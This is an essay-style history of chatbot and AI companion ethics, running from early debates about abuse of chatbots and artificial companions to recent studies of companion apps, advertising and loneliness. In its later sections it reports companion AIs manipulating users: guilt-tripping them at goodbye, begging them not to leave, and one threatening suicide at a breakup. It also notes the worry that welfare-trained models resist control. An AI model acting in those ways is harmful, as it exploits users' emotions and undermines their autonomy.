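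De Angeli thought it might be too early for a separate ethics of artificial agents, comparable to animal ethics. She considered the abuse a moral problem "if and only if" it might eventually harm the user. She believed it could, because chatbots loosen people's inhibitions and reinforce stereotypes, and she worried particularly about the effect on real women online. Her position therefore depends on the factual question of whether people who abuse chatbots come to treat other people worse.

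### Evidence that abuse spreads to people

In an interview for *Can Abuse of AI Agents Shape The Future of Human Computer Interaction?* (Faggella, 2015), Brahnam still said that practising abuse on agents "lends itself to real world abuse", but she offered no data.

Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck (2021), in *What’s to bullying a bot?*, analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, Carpenter's successor to Jabberwacky. Users were more aggressive and made more sexual comments when the bot seemed more human. This fits De Angeli's idea that people react against a machine that comes too close to being human, and suggests that designers may not get users to respect a bot more by making it more lifelike. But Cleverbot learns from what people type, so the way users talked may have affected how human it seemed. The comparison also doesn't show how the same users treated people.

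In 2018, Megan Strait and two colleagues studied 40 Twitter users who had written to Microsoft's chatbot Tay or to a robot named Sophia, some abusively and some not, and read 50 of each person's other tweets. Those who had abused the bots were also more abusive in general. Abuse of bots spilling over to people could explain this, but Strait's group favoured the simpler explanation that some people are unpleasant to everyone.

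A better test would randomly assign some people to a bot that invites abuse and others to one that discourages it, then track for months how both groups treat other people. Even then, the effect might be hard to detect. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* points out that researchers can rarely trace a long-term change in behaviour to one cause, and concludes that nobody has a solid answer on desensitisation. It is therefore still unclear whether abuse of bots spreads to people or gives users a harmless outlet.

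### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude

In 2009 De Angeli could treat harm to people as the only reason to care about the abuse of chatbots. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, adopted a rule that may also be meant to protect the chatbot. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI*, reported that the company had changed its usage policy to forbid such behaviour towards its models. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, the rule took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". Users may still vent their frustration, write dark fiction and test the models.

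Anthropic enforces the rule with a tool that lets Claude end a conversation after refusing and trying to change the subject. The company introduced the tool in August 2025 and described it as part of its work on "potential model welfare". Claude is not supposed to use it if the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Phyllis had also cut off abusive users, and Brahnam had complained that this put a program's dignity before a person's needs. Her complaint is weaker if the program might have interests of its own.

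Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. In a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, CubicleZombie (2026) writes that the company admits there is no evidence Claude can suffer but thinks the uncertainty justifies caution. Goa reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15 percent in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 later put its own chance at 15 to 20 percent. The model's estimate is weak evidence because it learned to discuss consciousness from human writing.

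SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's ban might protect the model, the user's character, or the people and models that come later. It also describes the AI Torture Chamber, a project that became notorious shortly before the ban. In one test, the project injected numbers associated with pain into a small model made by Alibaba. The model then wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." Many people demanded that the project be shut down. But a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence without feeling anything, so the reaction may have been an example of the ELIZA effect. Anthropic's ban would not have applied to the test, because it used another company's model on a private laptop.

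Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This argument could be right even if he is wrong about consciousness. It is a stronger objection to how companies train models than to a rule about users' behavior, though a tool that lets a model end a conversation is closer to what worries him. If Suleyman is right that Claude cannot suffer, Anthropic would have to defend its ban by showing that cruelty to a chatbot eventually harms people, as De Angeli and Brahnam might have done.

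## A proposed code of ethics and the Oxford forum on artificial companions, 2000 to 2010

While Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam studied people who treated chatbots cruelly, Joanna Bryson worried about people who treated machines too kindly. Bryson, an AI researcher who had worked on a humanoid robot at MIT, proposed a code of ethics for builders of artificial people in 2000. In 2007 she argued her case at a forum in Oxford, where other speakers were planning talking companions that would stay with one owner for life.

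### A league of humanoid-agent builders

Bryson joined MIT's Cog project in 1993, when the robot was a collection of aluminium and motors that did not yet work. In *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, Bryson (2000) recalls that many strangers, a lot of them doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, told her unprompted that it would be unethical to unplug Cog. When she said it was not plugged in, they answered that unplugging it would be wrong once it worked.

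The project's leaders at first held that people should treat a robot as deserving moral concern once they began to empathise with it. Bryson objected that people empathise with soap opera characters and pet rocks, yet fail to empathise with humans of another religion. Joseph Bates's group had been pleased that visitors asked what happened to the woggles when someone turned them off. Bryson thought such questions came from a confusion that made it easy for anyone selling books or intelligent products to exploit the public.

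Bryson expected sellers to exploit people's social drives, because there was "significant pressure from economic reward" to build agents that do so. Humans evolved to devote themselves to others who need their time. That time is limited, so when an agent seems to need attention and gets it, less is left for people who really need it. Most earlier critics had worried about the user, but Bryson's argument also covers the user's children, friends and neighbours, who may never use the machine.

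Bryson's solution was a professional league modelled on magicians' societies. Magicians deceive people for a living, and she credited their societies with teaching members their responsibilities and warning the public how deceptive magic can be. The code of the International Brotherhood of Magicians, which she reprinted, supports the comparison only weakly. Most of its six rules protect magicians from one another, and the first tells members to oppose exposing their methods to the public, whereas Bryson wanted her members to expose theirs.

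They would make three promises to consumers, beginning with honesty. Builders would not persuade anyone that an agent's needs matter as much as those of people or animals. Each product would state that the agent's apparent joy or suffering was a device made by a programmer "for the advantage of the consumer", and characters in children's products would say this themselves in simpler words. This goes further than admitting to being a machine, as ActiveBuddy's bots did. ELLEgirlBuddy would have had to tell girls that its worries about its body were invented. It could not honestly have said they were invented for the girls' advantage, because the bot existed to promote a magazine and its sponsors.

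Bryson called the second promise serenity, or the "right to autosave". She accepted that people would get attached to agents however they were labelled, so any agent that learned or developed had to come with a way to save its state in case of a crash or power cut. Builders also had to consider the user's feelings before limiting the recovery of a "dead" agent. She was thinking of programs on the owner's computer. Companions now usually run on a company's servers, and Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* points out that companies like Replika can delete or alter them at will. A saved copy is little use to someone with nothing to run it on, so the rule about builders limiting recovery now matters more than the one about saving.

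The third promise, selflessness, was not to build an agent that would suffer, have political ambitions or have good reason to fear its own death. If an agent became culturally valuable, its builders had to be able to recreate it, so that nobody would have to choose between saving it and saving a person or an animal. Bryson rejected consciousness as the test for moral concern because nobody knows what the word means. She had programmed a robot to remember where it had been and to announce when its battery fell by half a volt, and she felt no duty towards it. She preferred a test from research on farm pigs, whether bad housing did lasting damage to their behaviour, and saw no reason to make a program vulnerable in that way. But the promise assumes that builders know what they have built, and Anthropic's doubts about Claude suggest that a company today might break the promise without knowing.

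One reviewer took the proposal for a joke, and Bryson admitted that it was hard to be fully serious about something "so obviously fun". She planned low dues, a web page and T-shirts with slogans such as "Robots Won't Rule". The league seems never to have been formed, and Bryson later wrote of it only as something she had proposed. She had hoped that enough developers would follow the code to make up for those who did not, and that an informed public would "help police the others". But she conceded that a league of scientists would have few trade secrets to share with its members. A company under the financial pressure she described would have had little reason to join.

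### The COMPANIONS project

By 2007 the European Union was funding agents of the kind Bryson had in mind through COMPANIONS, a 12.88-million-euro project led by Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield. The Oxford Times' *Want an artificial pet* described it as a four-year project with 100 collaborators at 15 sites. Wilks had been chief researcher on the program that won the Loebner Prize in 1997. David Levy, who had sponsored that program, sat on the COMPANIONS governing council and wrote about the project for the bookseller Powell's.

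An artificial companion is a talking program or robot meant to stay with one owner for years and learn about that person. Wilks (2008) explained in the *Companions Project Newsletter* that its body hardly mattered as long as it could talk. It could be a face on a screen, a mobile phone or something like a handbag. He wanted it to become part of its owner's memory by discussing photographs and other records and turning them into a life story.

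The prototypes were modest. One spoke through a plastic rabbit with moving ears and asked its owner about breakfast, including the milk and sugar in their coffee. Another discussed an older person's photographs with them. Crook (2015), a developer on the project, describes Samuela, an animated character that listened to people talk about their day at work, judged their mood from their voice and words, and gave them advice. No program could yet talk freely about photographs, so the researchers also ran sessions in which a hidden person spoke for the character while the participant believed a computer was answering.

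On 26 October 2007 Wilks brought researchers from several disciplines to the Oxford Internet Institute for a forum on artificial companions. Dutton (2007), writing that day in *Digital Companions*, found the discussion more successful than most interdisciplinary ones. Wilks published the papers as an edited book in 2010. In a review of the book, *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, Masthoff complained that its contributors could not agree on what a companion was. Some meant software and others meant robots, and the afterword seemed to include her robot vacuum cleaner. She also noted that most chapters explained what companions should be like without reporting users' views.

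### Wilks on company for the old

Wilks thought old people would benefit from companions mainly because old people with pets live longer than those without, and because many sensible adults had felt guilty about neglecting a Tamagotchi. In a lecture published by Gresham College (2018), he concluded that a companion for the old would become an "essential lifespan and health improving object". He added that the elderly were a fast-growing group with money to spend on technology. The health claim does not follow from the examples of pets and Tamagotchis. A dog, unlike an artificial companion, is alive and needs walking, and guilt over a toy shows only that people get attached to toys. Timothy Bickmore's trial of Laura had already found that people could like an adviser more without exercising more.

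The first distinguishing feature of a companion in Wilks's *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?* (2010) is that its conversation never has to end. Wilks suggested giving it a very general goal: "keep the user happy and do what they ask if you can". It could judge its own performance by estimating how happy the user's remarks sounded, whereas Cobot had needed its users to type "reward" to show approval.

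Wilks saw that cheering people up is not always right. A companion might ask whether its owner wanted to be cheered up or would rather stay miserable, and one acting as a gym trainer might need to be harsh. In both cases, the companion is still judged by what its owner wants. By that standard, a companion that kept a lonely man happily talking all day would do very well, even if he stopped calling his friends.

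Wilks half seriously took as his model the Victorian lady's companion, who was polite, discreet, cheerful and well informed, kept her emotions under control and knew her place. He thought he would find it hard to abuse a computer like that. The emotional restraint is the best part of the idea, because a lonely owner is less likely to misunderstand a companion that never professes love. It also sets Wilks apart from contributors such as Daniela Romano, who, according to Masthoff, thought a companion must be able to express emotion.

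He was less restrained about children. He imagined a talking backpack, "small and hard to remove", that would always know where a child was, help the child cross roads and teach some French on the way to school. Masthoff thought this sounded like Big Brother and wondered how children would feel if their parents always knew what they were doing.

### Turkle and Floridi on authenticity

Sherry Turkle, who studied people's relationships with technology at MIT, gave a public lecture before the forum. According to the abstract of her chapter, on the John Benjamins page *Sherry Turkle*, most contributors to the book believed that only technical problems kept people from having robot companions. Turkle thought the more important problem was what such machines would do to people.

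In 1976 Turkle was teaching with Joseph Weizenbaum and thought ELIZA no more threatening than an interactive diary, because its users could see the gap between a program and a person. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she suspected that she had underestimated the bond between users and the program. Newer toys and robots made eye contact, followed people's movements and asked for care. She called these behaviours "Darwinian buttons", because people evolved to take them as signs that someone is there and interested. Asking for care was particularly effective. Most children who had looked after a Furby, a talking toy, refused a replacement when it broke and wanted their own "cured".

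In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues tried to undo the effect. They introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, which by then could move and imitate people. Cog's main developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent about half an hour showing each child how it worked, down to the instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. They may have understood the explanation and gone back to playing, so the study does not show that they still believed Cog cared about them. But it is good evidence that Bryson's honesty label would not prevent attachment. The label might still affect how much people were willing to sacrifice for a machine, which mattered more to Bryson.

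Turkle objected that a relationship requires two parties who can feel. She described Ruth, a 72-year-old in a nursing home whose son had broken off contact. Ruth stroked Paro, a robot seal, told it "Yes, you're sad, aren't you", and comforted herself by comforting it. Turkle did not deny that this comfort was real, but she asked whether an attachment based on a fiction could feel good and still be bad for people "as moral beings". This is hard to test because she did not say what the moral damage would be.

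Turkle's essay in the London Review of Books (2006) raised a more practical worry, that plans to give robots to children and old people would make society less likely to look for other ways to care for them. Her nursing home research suggested how this might happen. Families found it easier to leave an elderly parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall, and a relative who feels less guilty may visit less. Researchers could have checked this by counting visits before and after the robot Paro arrived, but Turkle reported no such count.

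Turkle's most memorable example was Richard, a former colleague whom a car accident had left severely disabled. Some of the staff at his rehabilitation centre had been cruel to him. One pulled him by the hair and another dragged him by his tubes. "A robot would never do that," he said, but he still preferred the person, because she "had a story" and he could find out about it. Other people preferred a robot. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in one of her studies, wished his robot doll were a bit smarter so that he could tell it his problems, since it would not criticise him. Turkle could explain why Richard's preference for a person was admirable, but she could not explain why Jonathan should have to choose a person too.

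The philosopher Luciano Floridi was much less troubled. In *Artificial Companions and their Philosophical Challenges*, he compared befriending a companion to taking recreational drugs, because people's view of what is wrong with either depends on what they think an authentic human life is. He thought that people were coming to see themselves as one kind of information-processing agent among many, and recommended treating artificial behaviour as no less genuine than natural behaviour. This does not really answer Turkle, because a robot's behaviour can be genuine robot behaviour without the robot caring about anyone.

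A later version, Floridi's *Artificial Intelligence's New Frontier*, defends pet-like companions by arguing that more than 150 million people already owned virtual pets on Neopets and nobody had raised a moral objection. But Turkle had already published her doubts about the Tamagotchi, a similar product. The cartoon pets also could not hold a conversation, so a lack of objections to them would be weak evidence about a companion that talks with its owner every day and remembers the answers.

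### Bryson on servants you own

Bryson titled her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), but explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own". Her definition of a robot included any program that listens and talks to people. People design, make and own these machines and decide their goals, so she thought it wrong to let anyone believe that a robot was a person or could take the blame for what it did.

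She proposed three steps for assessing what people lose by treating a companion as a person. Researchers would measure the time and money someone gives to it, identify what that person gives up to do so, and then judge whether the benefits outweigh the losses, both for the owner and for everyone affected by what the owner neglected. This turned the concern about misplaced devotion from her 2000 proposal into something researchers could study. ActiveBuddy had recorded how long teenagers talked to its bots, which covers part of the first step, but had published nothing on the other two.

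The third step can favour the machine. Bryson accepted that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, so an artificial companion might do them good too. She worried about people who had a choice. A robot is easier company than a person because its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory or switch it off and go to bed early. She suspected that radio, television and computer games had already used up some of people's drive to socialise, and that this might explain the decline in American community life documented by the political scientist Robert Putnam. She offered no evidence for this explanation over others.

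Bryson made a similar argument about organisations. An unstaffed railway station usually works well and may sell tickets in more languages than a village clerk could. But when a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, there is nobody to apologise or to find passengers a taxi to the airport. By automating the service, the company has lowered the standard of help customers can expect.

The word "slave" may have worked against Bryson, since De Angeli and her fellow organisers had linked the abuse of computers to seeing them as slaves. Bryson replied that dehumanising is wrong only when its target is human. This holds for the robot, but it does not settle whether giving orders to a humanlike slave is good for its owner.

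Wilks's Victorian companion was also subordinate, so he and Bryson disagreed less about a companion's rank than about whether it should invite affection. Levy's position was much further from Bryson's. According to Masthoff, he argued that many people would fall in love with companions and that this was completely normal. Bryson wanted owners to be able to switch them off whenever they liked. Both could be right, because Levy was making a prediction and Bryson a recommendation.

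### Secrets, memories and dependence

The philosopher Margaret Boden told the forum that artificial companions, which would learn a great deal over years of listening, were unsuitable as confidants. People keep most secrets from some people but not others, she argued, and a friend usually knows without being told not to repeat a remark to Tommy if it would upset him. A program would need an instruction every time, and its owner might forget to give one. Wilks replied that people have less natural discretion than Boden believed, and that a rule such as "never tell this to Tommy" is easy to program. He was probably right about the programming, but he also predicted that companions would in time gossip with one another without their owners' knowledge, which is another reason to worry about confiding in them.

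Companies, governments and researchers were a greater threat than Tommy. Wilks knew they might want what companions had learned, and he advertised a lecture at the Oxford Internet Institute on whether a manufacturer would demand access to it. He thought the problem would resolve itself if the law gave people ownership of their personal data, which it did not in most countries. But owners can sign their rights away without reading the terms, and Steeves and Kerr had made a similar complaint about ActiveBuddy's "opt-in" bots. Wilks also suggested a stronger protection: the law might treat talk with a companion like talk with a priest, a doctor or a spouse, so that the police could not simply take it as evidence.

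The contributors also foresaw disputes over a dead owner's memories. Wilks imagined an owner telling a companion to keep a secret from the children, even after the owner's death, and expected new laws on the ownership, inheritance and destruction of companions. Floridi asked who would keep the companion after a divorce, and whether heirs would reset or edit one that had outlived its owner. He also expected that a program with enough recordings of a person would one day imitate them after death so well that relatives might not notice the difference. Wilks thought such conversations might comfort the bereaved, but Floridi was more aware of the drawbacks and pointed out that people often need to forget in order to forgive.

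Malcolm Peltu and Wilks wrote up the discussion, first as a forum paper, *Close engagements with artificial companions*, and then as the book's last chapter, *Summary and discussion of the issues* (Peltu and Wilks, 2010). The forum paper recommended that a companion should make no technical demands on its user. Many old people would welcome that, but an owner who never has to look inside the program may never find out what it has stored. Bryson wanted owners to have access to the robot's programming as well as its friendly side, partly so that they would be less inclined to think of it as human.

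Bryson's safeguards were not easy to combine. She wanted every robot's memory backed up continuously somewhere else, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. The backup would also protect owners from losing a companion they loved. But it would put years of private conversation on someone else's computer, which was what worried Boden and Wilks.

Few later researchers seem to have used the summary. In November 2025 the publisher's page listed one publication citing the chapter, with a note that the list might be incomplete.

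### The British principles of robotics

Bryson's ideas had more influence on policy through a different meeting. In September 2010, British research councils invited about two dozen people to discuss how robots would fit into society. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, feared that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Officials also wanted to shift attention away from people spreading fear of robots in the media. The officials had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day drafting five principles, which the EPSRC published in 2011.

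The fourth principle says that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and should make their machine nature clear. Bryson says the academics raised this issue themselves and were strikingly united on it because they had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines. She gave the example of someone who hires a house sitter to keep a robot from being lonely, the kind of wasted devotion she had written about in 2000. The other principles ban robots as weapons except for national security, require them to comply with the law and privacy rights, treat them as products that must be safe, and require that someone be legally responsible for each one.

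The fourth principle is close to Bryson's first promise of 2000, and she helped write both. But it is narrower, because it forbids only deception that exploits vulnerable people. The maker of a companion that pretends to love a widower could argue that it was comforting him. The principles also leave out her right to autosave and do not mention the commercial pressure that led her to propose a code.

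Some roboticists objected that their machines had to deceive people in order to work, for instance to make someone feel less lonely. Bryson answered that they should first prove the deception was necessary, since people become deeply involved with fictional characters they know are not real. Bates had relied on the same fact when he built the woggles. Bryson's answer does not quite meet the objection, because a reader who loves a character in a novel does not expect to be loved back, and some of the people Turkle studied did. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott objected that the fourth principle could be used to condemn every robot companion, even an honestly labelled one, because some philosophers hold that all such companions are deceptive since a robot can never be a real social partner.

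The principles were guidelines without legal force. Bryson wrote in 2016 that she would love to see them become law but had not found a way to make that happen. In 2023 she claimed that 50 nations had in effect adopted the same five principles in 2019, when they signed up to AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. By her own account, the OECD replaced the rule about weapons with one about human wellbeing and changed the order of two others. She offered no evidence that the OECD's drafters had worked from the British text, and two groups writing sensible rules for the same technology could easily produce similar lists.

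## Warnings that can be checked against the record since 2023

Speakers at the 2007 Oxford forum argued about companions that barely worked. Millions of people now use companion apps built on large language models, so researchers can check many of the early warnings against what happened.

| Case | Who warned | Mechanism | Remedy | Measure of success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA and computer therapy | Weizenbaum | People trust a program that only seems to understand, and patients come to see themselves as objects | Keep computers out of therapy | Patients treated per hour; experts fooled |
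| Julia and Cobot | Foner; other players | A human manner misleads users, who waste their feelings on a program | Players warn one another | Whether players used and tolerated the bot; rewards |
| Loebner Prize | Shieber; Weizenbaum | A contest rewards tricks that hide a lack of understanding | A prize for real discoveries | Judges fooled; length of conversation |
| Believable characters and agents | Shneiderman; Lanier | Humanlike software blurs responsibility, and users simplify themselves to suit it | Direct control; profiles that users can edit | Whether an audience believed in the character |
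| SmarterChild and ELLEgirlBuddy | Kerr and Steeves | A bot's friendship draws out confidences, which improve the bot and its advertising | Informed consent, from parents for children | Users, messages, return visits, clicks |
| Laura | Bickmore and Picard | People who feel cared for are easier to persuade and exploit | Educate users | Bond with Laura; exercise |
| Abuse of chatbots | De Angeli; Brahnam; Whitby | Abusing bots loosens people's restraint towards one another | Bots that admit to being machines and give dull replies | None agreed |
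| Artificial companions | Bryson; Turkle | Machines that seem to need care take time from people | Honest labels; saved copies | The owner's happiness |

Nearly all these mechanisms start with people's social reactions to a machine, and none requires the machine to be intelligent. Most builders measured users' impressions of a program or how much they used it, and only Timothy Bickmore's group ran a trial to see whether its program helped anyone.

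Weizenbaum, Bickmore and Bryson had worked on the kinds of machines they worried about, while Kerr, Steeves and Turkle were outsiders. The insiders did not agree on a remedy.

The cases also differ in whether people had agreed to take part. Loebner Prize judges, visitors to the woggles and Laura's volunteers had, but Barry and Lara, who mistook Julia for a woman, had not. ActiveBuddy's users had chosen to chat with a bot, but many probably did not know what the company did with their words. ActiveBuddy was the only builder whose business depended on the conversations. Its bots are therefore closer to today's companion apps than the university projects, whose builders lost no money when a user left.

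### Bonds that keep users from leaving

When a user says goodbye is a good time to look for the exploitation that Bickmore, Picard and Bryson warned about, because the user wants to stop but the company may earn more if the conversation continues.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six widely used companion apps reply to a goodbye. The language model GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back by force.

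PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.ai to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent, an average of 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, which shows that a companion app can respond to goodbyes without manipulation.

The audit cannot show that a company wanted these replies. Character.ai hosts characters that its users create, and some clinging may be part of a character's role. Replika has less of an excuse, because it offers one companion and advertises it as "The AI companion who cares".

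De Freitas and his colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. After a plain farewell from Jessie, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The neediest reply, in which Jessie said it existed only for the user, kept them for 42 seconds.

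Curiosity explained the longest delays and anger led some people to write back, but enjoyment was not why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who kept typing repeated that they were leaving. The delays were short, and in De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them might lose customers.

Other features are easier to attribute to the companies, because somebody had to design them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu as they were in November 2025. Three gave users a daily reward for opening the app, and three had levels that tracked the "relationship" with a character and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Replika placed the companion's picture behind its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure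 when the user bought it something. When the researchers told Nomi they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study shows that companions behave this way but not how often.

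In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement". His average user spent about 30 minutes a day there, and the top one percent spent three to four hours. ActiveBuddy had waited for users to write first, but Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone from Paris, built a system that emails users after several days of silence. One sample message reads, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" It uses something the user confided, along with a claim of affection, to bring them back, much as Kerr and Steeves had feared. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users and about $100 in monthly revenue, which shows that one person can now build such a system with few resources.

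The warning that companies would use emotional bonds to keep users has come true. There is good evidence that companies try this and that some tactics briefly delay users from leaving, but weaker evidence that the tactics keep people for months against their own interests.

### Private talk as commercial data

Kerr and Steeves warned that teenagers would tell a friendly bot about themselves and that the company would use what they said for advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from them at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the advertisements.

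For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two advertisements to see how the system works. An advertiser describes the kinds of conversation in which its product would be relevant, and OpenAI uses the description to guide where the advertisement appears. An advertiser can also upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to accounts, but the list must match at least 25,000 users before the advertiser can target them. Uploading contact lists is common in online advertising. Targeting by conversation is closer to what Kerr and Steeves feared, because it relies on what people type to a chatbot that many use as a confidant.

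According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), OpenAI's rules for Europe allow personalised advertisements to draw on a user's earlier chats only with consent. Generic advertisements use the current chat, along with details such as location and time of day, and need no consent. The rules therefore meet Kerr and Steeves's complaint about consent for earlier chats, but not for the current one.

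OpenAI has said that it keeps advertisements away from subjects such as health and politics, and from users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are. Not every company is as careful. For The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a reporter posed as a 12-year-old in 52 chats with a chatbot called DeepAI and saw advertisements in 45 of them. A question about treatment for depression brought up a $39.99 meditation course. DeepAI's founder said that software generates the advertisements by combining the user's message with a product, and that the brands do not see the message. This resembles Kerr and Steeves's example of the website that steered a 14-year-old to a dieting company, except that DeepAI did not need a personality test.

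People as well as programs read the conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and a filter removes personal details, but OpenAI admits the filter misses some. The contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including where the person may live. Such a summary is closer to the "enormous personal profiles" of Kerr and Steeves than anything they could show for ActiveBuddy. On Seewa AI, Campo could read every chat, although the site told users their conversations were encrypted.

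The warning that companies would use intimate talk commercially has therefore proved correct. Kerr and Steeves also predicted a vicious circle, in which people's confidences help make a bot more like a friend, which leads them to confide more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt more comfortable telling a model about themselves when it was adjusted to seek a relationship with them more strongly, which supports part of this prediction. But people disclosed a lot to every version of the model, and Cox found that OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to seem less human and flatter users less. Whether the circle occurs remains unsettled, because companies can also use people's confidences to make a bot less like a friend.

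Lanier, Brown and Duguid worried instead that advertisers would influence the agent's own advice. ChatGPT's advertisements appear below its answers, so they are not evidence of this. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. These agents resemble what ActiveBuddy sold to Keebler and *ELLEgirl*. This warning also remains undecided until someone shows that payment changes what a chatbot recommends.

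### Replacing human company

Bryson had warned that agents would take time from people, while Bickmore and Picard thought they might also bring people together.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Pattie Maes, who had argued with Shneiderman about agents in 1997, is a co-author. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they chose.

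On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Every group used a chatbot, so the average changes could also have come from the season. The average user spent just over five minutes a day and the heaviest about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people like Luong's heaviest users, who chat for hours.

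In November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues published a trial titled *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to have AI assistants blocked, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Random assignment keeps the comparison from being skewed by lonely people choosing to chat more.

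People whose access to AI was blocked for two weeks ended up slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. They were still less lonely two weeks after the blocking ended, though that result is less reliable because a third of the comparison group had stopped answering by then, compared with a quarter of the blocked group.

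Eighty-four percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Bryson, Turkle and Bickmore had in mind machines built to show affection or invite it, but ChatGPT seems to have displaced people by being useful. The closest early parallel is Bryson's unstaffed railway station, which sells tickets well but leaves passengers with nobody to talk to. Nobody worried that newcomers who asked the chatbot Julia for directions would stop asking other players.

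There is also evidence that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but so did that of the group without a chatbot, so the chatbot probably did not cause that decline. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a comparison in which a companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it cites, texting a person every day helped more than texting a companion, though the human pairs had briefly met first.

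These results can all be true, because a companion may comfort someone this evening and still leave that person with fewer friends next year. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises the research similarly, reporting relief for isolated people but greater loneliness among heavy, dependent users who already lack support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, but this link does not establish causation.

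It is unclear whether this warning was correct. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is good evidence that chatbots can displace some human contact, but it mostly tested a work tool and did not test whether a machine's apparent affection or need draws people away from each other.

### Losing a companion

Bryson's "right to autosave" was based on the assumption that losing an agent would hurt people even if the agent was honestly labeled. The first large test came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users reacted with something like grief. They still had their companions, but many felt that the companions' personalities had changed.

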